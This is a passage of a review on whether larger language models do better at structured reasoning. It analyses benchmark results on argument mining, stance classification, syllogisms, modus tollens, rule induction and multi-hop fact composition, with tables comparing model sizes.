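An ontology supplies the candidates, but in an essay the model also has to find the statements. Argument mining involves marking the statements in a text, giving each a role, and recording which ones support or attack others. *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task* (Kawarada, Hirao and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful comparison of model sizes. It appeared at a conference in March 2024, two years before a preprint copy, so its models are from the T5 generation.

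Kawarada and colleagues used student essays to fine-tune four sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The model copies out each statement in brackets and adds its role and the statement it supports or attacks. The role is "major claim" for the essay's overall position, "claim" for a point for or against that position, and "premise" for a reason behind a claim or another premise. They trained each size three times and averaged the F1 scores, first with whole essays as input and then again with single paragraphs.

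| Parameters (billions) | Statements, whole essay | Links, whole essay | Statements, paragraph | Links, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 75.2 | 52.0 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.77 | 77.8 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 77.9 | 60.9 |
| 11 | 80.2 | 61.2 | 78.4 | 61.9 |

On whole essays, the score for links rose 9.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the score for statements rose 5.0. Links started further behind, so both gains closed about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, although in points the result looks like the reverse of the one on entailment trees. Medical abstracts and citizens' comments on proposed regulations gave the same pattern. On the abstracts, links rose from 38.3 to 47.7 and statements from 68.8 to 72.9. As on entailment trees, some of the gain in links must come from finding statements more accurately.

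Kawarada and colleagues found that increasing model size from 3 to 11 billion parameters raised the link score on whole essays by 4.4 points. The score for premises barely changed (82.87 to 83.01), but the score for claims rose from 66.12 to 71.57, and the score for links between claims and the major claim rose from 45.33 to 57.14. Premises sit in the same paragraph as the claim they support, whereas a claim and the major claim can be several paragraphs apart, so the researchers concluded that the largest model was better at connecting distant statements. Consistent with this, the same increase in size added only 0.9 points on single paragraphs, which have no distant statements to connect.

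However, the gains in identifying claims and in linking them partly overlap. This labelling scheme marks each claim as "for" or "against" the major claim, so labelling a claim also links it. In one essay on advertising, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled a complaint about higher prices and fake information as a premise and linked it to the statement that advertisements have no downsides. The 11-billion-parameter model correctly labelled it as a claim against the major claim. Getting that label right requires working out what the whole essay argues, as well as recognising the type of sentence.

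There is also some reason to doubt the size of the jump. Plain T5, which lacks the instruction training, gained only 1.1 points on links when it grew from 3 to 11 billion parameters, after gaining 4.8 from 0.77 to 3 billion. Over the full range the two families improved by similar amounts (7.4 and 9.2 points), but the big step comes at a different size in each. A steady gain with a few points of noise would produce this pattern.

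Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq (2025), in *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned eight newer models from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 and beat the earlier best results on every sub-task of the same three datasets. Guida et al. (2025) tested four models on online opinion comments and likewise found the large and the fine-tuned ones strongest, though they still made mistakes on long and nuanced comments. Court judgments are an exception. Held and Habernal, in *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, compared Flan-T5 and Llama 3 with RoBERTa, an older and far smaller model, on identifying fine-grained types of legal argument. Neither fine-tuning nor prompting gave the larger models the advantage the researchers were looking for.

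### For, against or neither

Deciding whether a sentence supports a position, opposes it or makes no argument is a simpler task. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on it, from very small to very large, using the same four prompt wordings and no solved examples. They used two datasets. UKP contains sentences about eight controversial topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, and guessing would score 33%. Args.me comes from debate websites and has only two labels, "for" and "against".

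Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 37.3% on UKP with 1 billion parameters, 53.5% with 3 billion, 65.4% with 8 billion and 70.9% with 70 billion. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters added about 16 points, while going from 8 to 70 billion added 5.5. Larger models were also more consistent when Pietroń and colleagues asked them the same question three times.

Beyond that point, training counts for more than size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, reached 76.1%, ahead of every 70-billion Llama, and GPT-5.2 led with 78.0%. A 70-billion Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further with the help of its reasoning model R1 gained 3.4 points without growing at all. Even a cheap trick at the time of use can stand in for size. When the researchers took a majority vote over the four wordings, the 8-billion Llama rose to 71.4%, level with a 70-billion Llama answering once. (On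 Args.me the vote closed only about a third of the distance.)

The most common mistake was finding an argument in a neutral sentence. The small Qwen models made the same kind of error by accepting nearly every class the search program suggested.

### Where a statement begins and ends

Most tests of this kind give the model sentences already cut out of the text. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out the hard part, because models already classify relations fairly well but are not good at finding the exact stretch of text that makes up a claim or premise. They used only models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to keep gains from scale out of their results, so their work can't show whether a much larger model would fix the problem.

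Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, used the much stronger models GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Their system lists the statements in a text, identifies the main conclusion, and finds the statements that support or attack it. It repeats this last step for each statement it finds. On medical abstracts, the F1 score for links was 20.8 when the system found its own statements and 51.5 when the researchers supplied them. On student essays, the scores were 0.4 and 22.9.

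A link score of 0.4 from models of that class understates what they found, because the scorer accepts a statement only if it matches the annotators' text exactly. When Pirozelli and colleagues counted any statement that overlapped the annotators' version by 60%, F1 for finding statements was about 82 on the essays and 68 on the abstracts. So the system usually found the right content but put the boundaries in the wrong place. Annotators follow detailed rules about where a premise starts, and a model that has seen no labelled examples can hardly guess them. A fine-tuned system from 2022, built on a model of about 149 million parameters, scored 85.2 on the essays' exact boundaries, against 33.0 for Pirozelli's system. The gap comes from learning the annotators' convention from examples, so more parameters would probably not close it.

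On the essays, the models linked statements poorly even when the statements were supplied, scoring 22.9 against 55.7 for the fine-tuned system, which found its own statements. Essays are much longer than the abstracts, so the distance between statements again seems to be part of the difficulty, here for models with well over 11 billion parameters.

### A benchmark where bigger is sometimes worse

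T2S-Bench fits the simple picture worst. *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 45 models could recover diagrams in scientific papers from the passages that describe them. It includes 500 multiple-choice questions that require following several links. One, from a paper about a memory system for chatbots, asks which component must carry information from the archive to the working memory, although the text never connects the two directly.

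A further 87 diagrams test the parts separately. For links, the model receives the text and all the nodes and must draw the connections, which the researchers score with F1. For nodes, it receives the text and an unlabelled diagram, with the links drawn in, and must name each node. The node score is the average similarity in meaning between the model's labels and the true ones. This table shows a selection, rounded to whole numbers:

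| Model | Parameters (billions) | Questions right (%) | Node score | Link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 57 | 44 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 50 | 42 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 48 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 69 | 43 | 74 |
| Qwen3 | 235 (22 active) | 63 | 49 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published | 77 | 56 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 81 | 58 | 84 |

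Two results fit poorly with the idea that size mainly improves recognition. First, scores don't rise steadily with size. The largest Llama did worse than the 70-billion-parameter one on questions and nodes, and the largest Qwen3 did worse than the 32-billion-parameter one on questions. Second, strong models do far better on links than on nodes, the opposite of what one would expect from entailment trees. Llama also gained more on links (12 points) than on nodes (8 points) between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

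The gap between the node and link scores is partly due to how they are measured. The best node score, 58.1, is an average similarity rather than the share of nodes found, and a sensible label loses marks if it is worded differently. The link test supplies every node, so mistakes in finding nodes can't cause errors in the links. Because the two scores are on different scales, they don't fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that finding nodes is far harder than linking them.

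The tasks also differ in kind from the parts of an entailment tree. A model chooses a tree's leaves by picking sentences from a list, but it names a diagram node by writing a short phrase for an empty box, given the box's position. The difference is greater for links. The text of a paper usually describes how its components connect, so the model can draw the arrows by reading. The input for an entailment tree doesn't indicate which facts belong together, so the model has to work out that two facts jointly imply something new.

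Answer format may partly explain why scores drop among the largest models. The scorer accepted only an exact form of reply, and MiniMax-M2, one of the 45 models, got 4% of the questions right, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama got 25%. A model that can write coherent text doesn't score that low because it reads poorly, so many of its replies were probably in a form the scorer couldn't use. The 405-billion-parameter Llama may have lost some points the same way. If so, the benchmark is weaker evidence against size than Wang and colleagues suggest when they conclude that scaling alone is insufficient.

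Complexity had a clearer effect. Link scores fell sharply as diagrams grew, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama dropped to nearly zero on those with more than 14 nodes, while DeepSeek-R1 held up until about that point. Training and prompting helped small models too. When Wang and colleagues asked the 8-billion Llama to list nodes and links before answering, its score on the questions rose from 24.2% to 32.5%, and reinforcement learning on 1,200 examples raised it to 38.1%. The 70-billion model scored 56.6%, so size made a much larger difference on this task, at least in this size range.

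### Relations the question leaves out

Sometimes a question depends on relations that its text doesn't mention. "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of *Origin of Species*?" can be answered by comparing the year Linnaeus died with the year the book came out, but the question mentions neither date. In *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*, Katz, Geva and Berant (2022) collected 615 questions of this sort and asked GPT-3 models to list the entity and relation pairs needed, here "Linnaeus, year of death" and "*Origin of Species*, year of publication". The model has to name the relations but not look up the facts or answer the question.

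The researchers scored concepts, such as Linnaeus and the book, by recall and precision. For relations, they measured coverage, the share of the annotators' relations that the model named in the same or similar words. OpenAI did not publish its models' sizes, so the parameter counts are outside estimates.

| Parameters | Concept recall | Concept precision | Relation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
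| 1.3 billion | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

Precision on concepts shows no trend with model size, unlike in the ontology study. The concepts are words in the question, and with 16 solved examples in the prompt even a small model rarely picks a wrong one. Relation coverage doubled, but nearly all of the rise came by 6.7 billion parameters. The 26-fold increase from there to 175 billion added 0.01, which is within the error. Another 175-billion-parameter model, which OpenAI had trained differently, reached 0.52. Here too, changing the training at a fixed size raised coverage more than the 26-fold increase in size.

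Katz and colleagues then tested whether recognising the relations helped the model answer the questions. The model answered from the question alone, after writing out its own relations, and with the correct relations in the prompt. Supplying the correct relations didn't improve accuracy on any of the three sets of questions. On one set of common-sense questions, writing out its own relations raised the model's accuracy by 4.5 points, which is odd given that the correct ones didn't help. Across individual questions, the correlation between relation coverage and a correct answer was close to zero.

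A model can identify what to compare and still get the comparison wrong, because it recalls the wrong date or fails to use the right one. Models can fail in a similar way when they combine two facts without writing out the steps and have to identify the unstated entity that connects them. The experiment tested 2022 models, and current ones answer such questions much better, but it still separates the ability to identify what to compare from the ability to compare correctly, which a single accuracy figure would combine.

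### Which kinds of recognition improve with size

Larger models are better at rejecting plausible wrong candidates, such as the wrong class for a term or a neutral sentence that resembles an argument. This is probably why T5-11B did well at picking leaves from among distractors. Larger models are also better at finding links that a text expresses but spreads over several paragraphs or a large diagram. These gains come at different sizes. Most of the improvement in sorting sentences into for and against, and in naming unstated relations, came by about 8 billion parameters. The dense ontology models improved most between 9 and 27 billion, and Llama's jump on the T2S-Bench questions came between 8 and 70 billion.

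Increasing model size helps little in finding things that small models already find, such as premises in a paragraph or concepts named in a question. It also helps little with tasks that depend on someone else's conventions, such as marking exact statement boundaries or identifying the specialist relations in an ontology, though labelled examples clearly help with the boundaries.

Finding links between statements can take either recognition or inference. A larger model is more likely to notice a link when the text itself connects the two statements. The near-zero gain on entailment trees came from a test in which the text didn't state the links, so models had to infer them.

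## Choosing and applying the right type of logical step

The entailment-tree scores don't show whether larger models choose and carry out the right type of step. Tests of single steps come closer to showing this.

*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) illustrates several patterns with the sentence "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding." Adding a second premise gives three well-known arguments.

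| Pattern | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Mary was there | Sue was there | Yes |
| Modus tollens | Sue was not there | Mary was not there | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | Sue was there | Mary was there | No, Sue may have gone without her |

For the modus tollens argument, a model could name the rule, apply it by writing "Mary was not there" when given the premises, or judge whether the conclusion of the finished argument follows. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. Many people reason by modus tollens without having heard of it, and a student can recite the rule and still accept an argument that affirms the consequent.

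Most tests measure how well a model judges whether an argument is valid, because yes-or-no answers are easy to score. But a model that always answers "yes" gets every valid argument right, so the proportion of valid arguments in a test can determine how model size appears to affect performance.

### Judging whether a conclusion follows

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models on both kinds, using 20 sensible versions of each pattern and 20 with made-up words ("If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled") so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. Larger models generally did better, though most showed clear weaknesses, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced mistakes. Answers to the sensible and nonsense versions correlated at 0.85, which suggests that the models responded mainly to the form of the argument.

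In *LogicAsker*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 34 basic rules of logic and a set of common fallacies. Spotting fallacies was the weakest skill for four of the six models.

Increasing a model's size can even make this weakness worse. *CLEAR-3K* (2025), a benchmark, pairs true statements and asks whether one explains the other. It reports that Llama with 1 billion parameters accepted only 12% of the real explanations but rejected 87% of the false ones. At 70 billion parameters, it accepted 85% of the real ones and rejected 64% of the false ones. The average of the two rates rose from about 50% to about 75%, so the larger model was better at telling them apart. But a test with only real explanations would have shown a much larger gain, and one with only false explanations would have shown a decline.

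### The modus tollens task where larger models did worse

A lopsided test of this kind produced one of the best-known results on size and logic. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Sicong Huang and Daniel Wurgaft submitted one of the 11 winning tasks, which tests modus tollens. In one example, the premises are that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The task is to decide whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. The correct answer is yes, and people agreed with the task's answers 98.8% of the time.

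In every model series that the contest evaluated, accuracy on modus tollens started high and then fell sharply, typically from near 100% for small models to near 0% for larger ones. McKenzie and colleagues ordered the models by training computation, which grows with both model size and the amount of training data. Their explanation is that people often get modus tollens wrong, so a model that is better at imitating human text learns the mistake.

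But the right answer to all 1,236 questions is "yes". Small models probably scored well because they tended to answer "yes", and the task gives no evidence that they could reason by modus tollens. The sharp drop in scores at larger sizes is more informative, since it shows models consistently giving the wrong answer to a simple valid argument.

Later and larger models recovered, and GPT-4 came close to a perfect score. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on the contest's tasks. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell and then rose again with size. Modus tollens performance improved over the last two sizes, but the 540-billion-parameter model still scored below the smallest one. Given the all-"yes" answers, that comparison is weak evidence of which of the two reasons better.

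Modus tollens is still the harder pattern when the premises include words such as "probably". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports accuracy of 69.5% on a probabilistic version of modus ponens and 54.7% on modus tollens. Gemma 3, a family of small Google models, scored 50.0% at 270 million parameters, 53.7% at 1 billion and 52.9% at 4 billion, so a 15-fold increase in size left it barely above guessing. The 1-billion model's accuracy differed by 74.5 percentage points between questions with the answer "yes" and those with the answer "no".

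### Syllogisms and two standards of validity

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about classes, such as "All bakers are artists; some bakers are chemists; so some artists are chemists". There are 64 pairs of premises, and in 37 of them nothing follows. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on all 64 pairs, using 30 sets of words. The models, which had only been pre-trained, chose between eight conclusions and "nothing follows".

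Larger models were generally more accurate. The two largest beat human participants, who averaged roughly 50%. The second largest did best, at about 75%, slightly ahead of the largest. On some syllogisms, though, accuracy fell as models grew. Larger models were also somewhat more likely to commit human-like fallacies with confidence. For example, from "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists.

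These figures leave out the 37 pairs from which nothing follows, because the models almost never gave that answer. A model that scored 75% on the other 27 pairs and close to zero on these would score about 32% across all 64. Eisape and colleagues found that their step-by-step prompt made this problem worse, and that another method could get the models to give the answer.

Current models have largely solved such problems. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that six of 14 models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. It credits architecture and training rather than size, but includes no controlled comparison of model sizes to support this.

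Whether an inference is valid also depends on the logic used. In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "All unicorns are hairy animals" implies that unicorns exist. In modern logic, it means "if anything is a unicorn, it is a hairy animal", which can be true even if there are no unicorns. Nine of the 24 syllogisms that are valid in traditional logic are therefore invalid in modern logic.

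Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, used those nine to trace which logic language models follow as they get larger. This table gives the percentage of answers that match modern logic, for English syllogisms whose subject doesn't exist. "Thinking" marks versions with reasoning training.

| Qwen3 parameters (billions) | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
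| 1.7 | 47.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 61.7 | 77.6 |
| 8 | 64.6 | 97.2 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 68.5 | 82.1 |
| 30 (3 active) | 95.7 | 84.1 |
| 235 (22 active) | 99.8 | 99.4 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that increasing size shifts models from traditional to modern logic and that thinking speeds up this shift. The claim about thinking is better supported. Thinking added 33 points at 8 billion parameters, while increasing model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters without thinking added six. Without thinking, the two mixture-of-experts models did far better than the dense ones. Something other than size must explain this difference, because one of the two has 30 billion parameters and is no larger than the dense 32-billion model. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 stayed close to the traditional answers at every size except the smallest Llama, whose answers were close to random.

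The "traditional" starting point is doubtful too. All 24 forms are valid in traditional logic, so a model that accepts everything scores 100% by that standard and 15/24, or 62.5%, by the modern one. The 0.6-billion-parameter model got exactly these scores. The test can't distinguish a model that applies traditional logic from one that always answers "valid", but including syllogisms that are invalid under both standards would have done so. The result for the best models is clearer, since GPT-5 matched modern logic on every question.

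### Carrying out an operation by name

Testing whether a model can apply a rule means asking it to perform one. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, did this with the simplest inferences in logic, those from a single premise. Their benchmark, IIBench, has 5,284 questions of two main kinds. The first names an operation:

- **Conversion** swaps the two terms. "No birds are mammals" becomes "No mammals are birds". "All dogs are animals" becomes only "Some animals are dogs".
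- **Obversion** flips the sentence between affirmative and negative and negates the second term. "All humans are mortal" becomes "No humans are non-mortal".
- **Contraposition** swaps the terms and negates both. "All dogs are animals" becomes "All non-animals are non-dogs".

In the second kind of task, the model is given one sentence as true, with no operation named, and must decide whether another sentence with the same terms is true, false or undetermined. For instance, if all S are P, then "Some S are not P" is false. Jiang and colleagues call the two abilities execution and understanding.

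| Model | Named operations (%) | Relations between sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.4 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 38.7 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 18.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 43.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6 | 76.4 |
| o3 | 97.9 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4 | 99.8 |

Both scores rose with model size within each open family. All four open models scored zero on converting "all" sentences. In conversion, they typically got the quantifier wrong, for example by turning "All dogs are animals" into "All animals are dogs", an error similar to affirming the consequent. On relations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama never answered "undetermined" correctly, while the 70-billion-parameter one did so 59% of the time. Much of the gain from size thus came from learning to answer that nothing follows, which PaLM 2 avoided doing.

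Jiang and colleagues estimate that scale improves execution about four times as much as understanding, but the pairs of open models don't show that ratio. Llama gained 22 points on operations and 26 on relations, and Qwen gained 25 and 13. The estimate probably depends heavily on closed models such as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored nearly perfectly on operations but poorly on relations.

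The low score for o3 may not be a failure. It scored at least 98.8% on eight of the 12 relations and between 23% and 38% on the other four, which include whether "Some S are P" follows from "All S are P". Those are the only four that hold in traditional logic but not in modern logic, and Zang and colleagues found that o3 follows modern logic almost without exception. IIBench's answers follow traditional logic. Its classes have members, which supports those answers, but judged by form alone, "undetermined" is correct.

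Models also fail at some named operations because they don't know what the name means. When Jiang and colleagues added definitions to the prompt, models of about 70 billion parameters gained 48 points on contraposition, and solved examples added another 26. Models below 10 billion did not improve with the definition but gained 32 points from the examples. The strongest models did slightly worse with both. The 70-billion-parameter models could evidently do much of the operation once they knew what the word meant.

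### Translating, refuting and judging

The clearest separation of skills comes from Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*. Their benchmark has three tasks:

- **Validity.** The model reads a few premises and picks which of six conclusions must be true.
- **Symbolization.** The model translates a sentence into logical notation. "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀x(Fx → Gx), which reads "for every x, if x is F then x is G".
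- **Countermodel.** The model gets an invalid argument and describes a small world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

A countermodel for affirming the consequent at the wedding is a guest list with Sue on it and without Mary. In the benchmark, the model must fill a world of three objects so that every premise holds at once. A theorem-proving program called Z3 checks the symbolization and countermodel answers. Half of the validity and symbolization questions use nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll, but scores barely differed from those in plain English, so the models weren't relying on knowledge of the subject. The English scores, with the countermodel task in neither language, are:

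| Model | Validity (%) | Symbolization (%) | Countermodel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 86 | 69 | 12 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 97 | 85 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 72 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 76 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 79 | 13 |

(The paper gives Qwen3 89% on countermodels, but 261 correct answers out of 300 is 87%.)

The larger Llama closed about three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score on validity, nearly two-thirds on symbolization and 12% on countermodels. Qwen3 has less than half as many parameters but solved most of the countermodel problems. It has reasoning training, and its written working was 7.5 times as long as the other models' on average.

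Rabern and colleagues infer that most models judge validity by surface patterns rather than rules, which seems hasty. Building a countermodel requires searching through many possible worlds and writing the result in an exact format. A person may see at once that an argument is invalid without being able to write down a world that satisfies seven premises. The wrong answers on validity are more informative. In 58% of them, the model chose the right conclusion along with one or more that didn't follow, so these models more often accepted extra conclusions than missed the valid one.

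### Finding a rule that fits examples

In all of these tests the model reasons from premises to a conclusion. Induction runs the other way, from examples to a rule that explains them. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, built a benchmark of such problems, SLR-Bench. The model reads descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, with the colour, length and other features of every car. It must write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". With B for the background facts, H for the proposed rule, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the positive and negative examples, the rule is correct if

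B ∪ H ⊨ E⁺ and B ∪ H ⊭ E⁻

or in words, if the facts and the rule together imply every eastbound example and none of the westbound ones. The model writes the rule in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a program runs it. That yields one score for whether the rule is well formed and another for whether it is right.

| Model | Well formed (%) | Right, basic (%) | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
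|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80 | 70 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100 | 90 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 100 | 94 | 47 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, 70 billion, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 98 | 67 | 8 | 4 |
| o3 | 80 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 |

The ability to write well-formed rules is almost completely separate from the ability to find the correct ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote valid Prolog every time but found the right rule for only 22% of the easy problems. One in five of o3's rules was malformed, yet it solved nearly half of the hard problems.

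Across the three models without reasoning training, the score on the easy tier rises from 7% to 22% to 47% (OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5), but all three stay at 5% or below on the harder tiers. Helff and colleagues' conclusion that more parameters bring only marginal gains is therefore right for the harder tiers but understates the trend on the easy one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's outputs beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on the easy tier and did slightly better on the harder ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on thousands of train problems, solved 54% of the easy tier and 18% of the medium one, more than GPT-4.5 on both, though it had practised on this type of puzzle.

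### Whether the format of training steps affects soundness

Better examples of steps might help with the kinds of step for which model size does little. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions in ordinary English or in logical symbols. They then used their evaluation framework, FineLogic, to check whether every step of a solution was valid, whether every step's conclusion was used later in the solution (relevant), and whether every step applied only one rule (atomic). GPT-4.1-mini judged validity and atomicity, and its judgements matched people's on over 98% of 200 steps.

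| Model and training | All steps valid (%) | All relevant (%) | All atomic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, examples in prompt | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Same, trained on English steps | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Same, trained on structured symbolic steps | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, examples in prompt | 10.1 | 35.1 | 2.6 |
| Same, trained on English steps | 27.6 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
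| Same, trained on structured symbolic steps | 35.3 | 9.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o, examples in prompt | 7.6 | 56.2 | 4.4 |

Training in either English or symbols made valid solutions several times more common. English improved validity more for Llama, while symbols improved it more for Qwen. In both models, symbols roughly doubled the share of solutions made entirely of single-rule steps. Llama got more answers right with English than with symbols, scoring 67.5% against 63.2% on FLD, a set of synthetic proofs, and 71.3% against 59.7% on Multi-LogiEval, which was not used in training.

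GPT-4o scored only 7.6% on validity, although it got 58% of answers right on FLD. One bad step makes a whole solution invalid, and GPT-4o had not been trained on this style of proof, so a step that combines several inferences or leaves out a premise would count against it. Still, without such training, GPT-4o had no advantage over a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model despite its larger size.

Models can also be better at judging a step than at applying one, at least within a long proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write proofs in a bare formal language that a program can check line by line. The proofs often contained a faulty inference that the same model called invalid when shown it alone. Many of the proofs had a good overall plan but went wrong in the details.

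### Does a model need to name the step?

Researchers have hardly tested naming the type of a logical step on its own, and none of these studies measures it across model sizes. It doesn't seem to be the difficult part. Hong and colleagues' classifier usually agreed with human labels, and specifying which type of step METGEN's modules should perform barely improved their trees.

Several training experiments suggest that a model can reason well without making the rules explicit. Rabern and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 100,000 translations into symbols and 100,000 countermodels. Its symbolization score rose by 84 points, but its validity score fell by about six. Wan and colleagues trained ChatGPT on their basic rules, which raised its score on questions about those rules from 77.6% to 99.5% but its score on LogiQA, a general test of logical reading, only from 40.6% to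 41.0%. Jiang and colleagues raised two small models' scores on single-premise inferences from under 40% to over 90%, but the models got slightly worse at syllogisms. The models also improved on seven other reasoning tests, mostly by a few points, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the basic operations are a foundation for other reasoning. The drop on syllogisms counts against that interpretation, because syllogisms should depend on those operations most directly.

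However, naming an operation can make clear which rule applies when the wording is ambiguous. When Jiang and colleagues asked o3 for the conversion of an "all" sentence, it gave the textbook "some" sentence 97% of the time. When they asked whether "some" follows from "all" without naming an operation, it gave the textbook answer 38% of the time. Neither answer is a logical error, but only the first question specifies which logic applies.

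Naming the rule used at each step also helps whoever has to check the argument. Rabern and colleagues argue that a system that reasons without explicit rules can't be held to account for its conclusions or corrected. That is too strong if the aim is only to get answers right, since models with better answers often write worse steps by FineLogic's measures. It is more convincing when someone else must rely on the argument. If each line states its rule and premises, a reader or a program can test that line alone, and models in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's experiments caught their own mistakes this way.

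## Combining facts without writing the steps

Unlike the logic tests, which state every premise, many ordinary questions require the model to supply facts from its own parameters. Completing the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" takes two facts: Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and his mother was named Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but isn't named in the prompt. If the model first writes "the singer is Stevie Wonder", it then only has to recall his mother's name. If it has to answer immediately, it must identify the bridge entity and use it inside the network. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning, where each fact is one hop.

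A two-fact question is roughly the smallest possible structured argument, with two premises and one link. It is therefore a clean test of whether larger models only store more premises or also combine them better.

### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know one of the facts. The compositionality gap removes those cases by counting only questions whose parts the model answers correctly:

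gap = (both parts right, combined question wrong) / (both parts right)

Suppose a small model gets 100 questions that each combine two facts. It recalls both facts for 60 of them and answers 36 of those 60 correctly, so it fails on 24 of the 60, a gap of 40%. A larger model recalls both facts for 80 and answers 48 of those correctly, so its gap is also 40% (32/80). Its 12 additional correct answers come entirely from recalling more facts.

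Press and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2022, found this pattern in the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on single facts rose faster with model size than accuracy on combined questions, and the gap didn't shrink, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024).

The gap does shrink in newer models, up to a point. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks with 100 examples each. In one, the model is given a park's name and must give the capital of the country the park is in. The others go from a book to its author's birth year, from an English word to the Spanish for its opposite, and from a number to twice the sum of that number and 100.

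| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest | 1 | 72 |
| Llama 3, largest | 405 | 39 |
| OLMo 2, smallest | 1 | 74 |
| OLMo 2, largest | 32 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning training) | 671 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 49 |
| o4-mini (reasoning training) | not published | 18 |

In both open model families, each increase in size improved performance less than the one before. Llama 3 did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters, although only the larger model had instruction training, so size was not the only difference. GPT-4o did no better than the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

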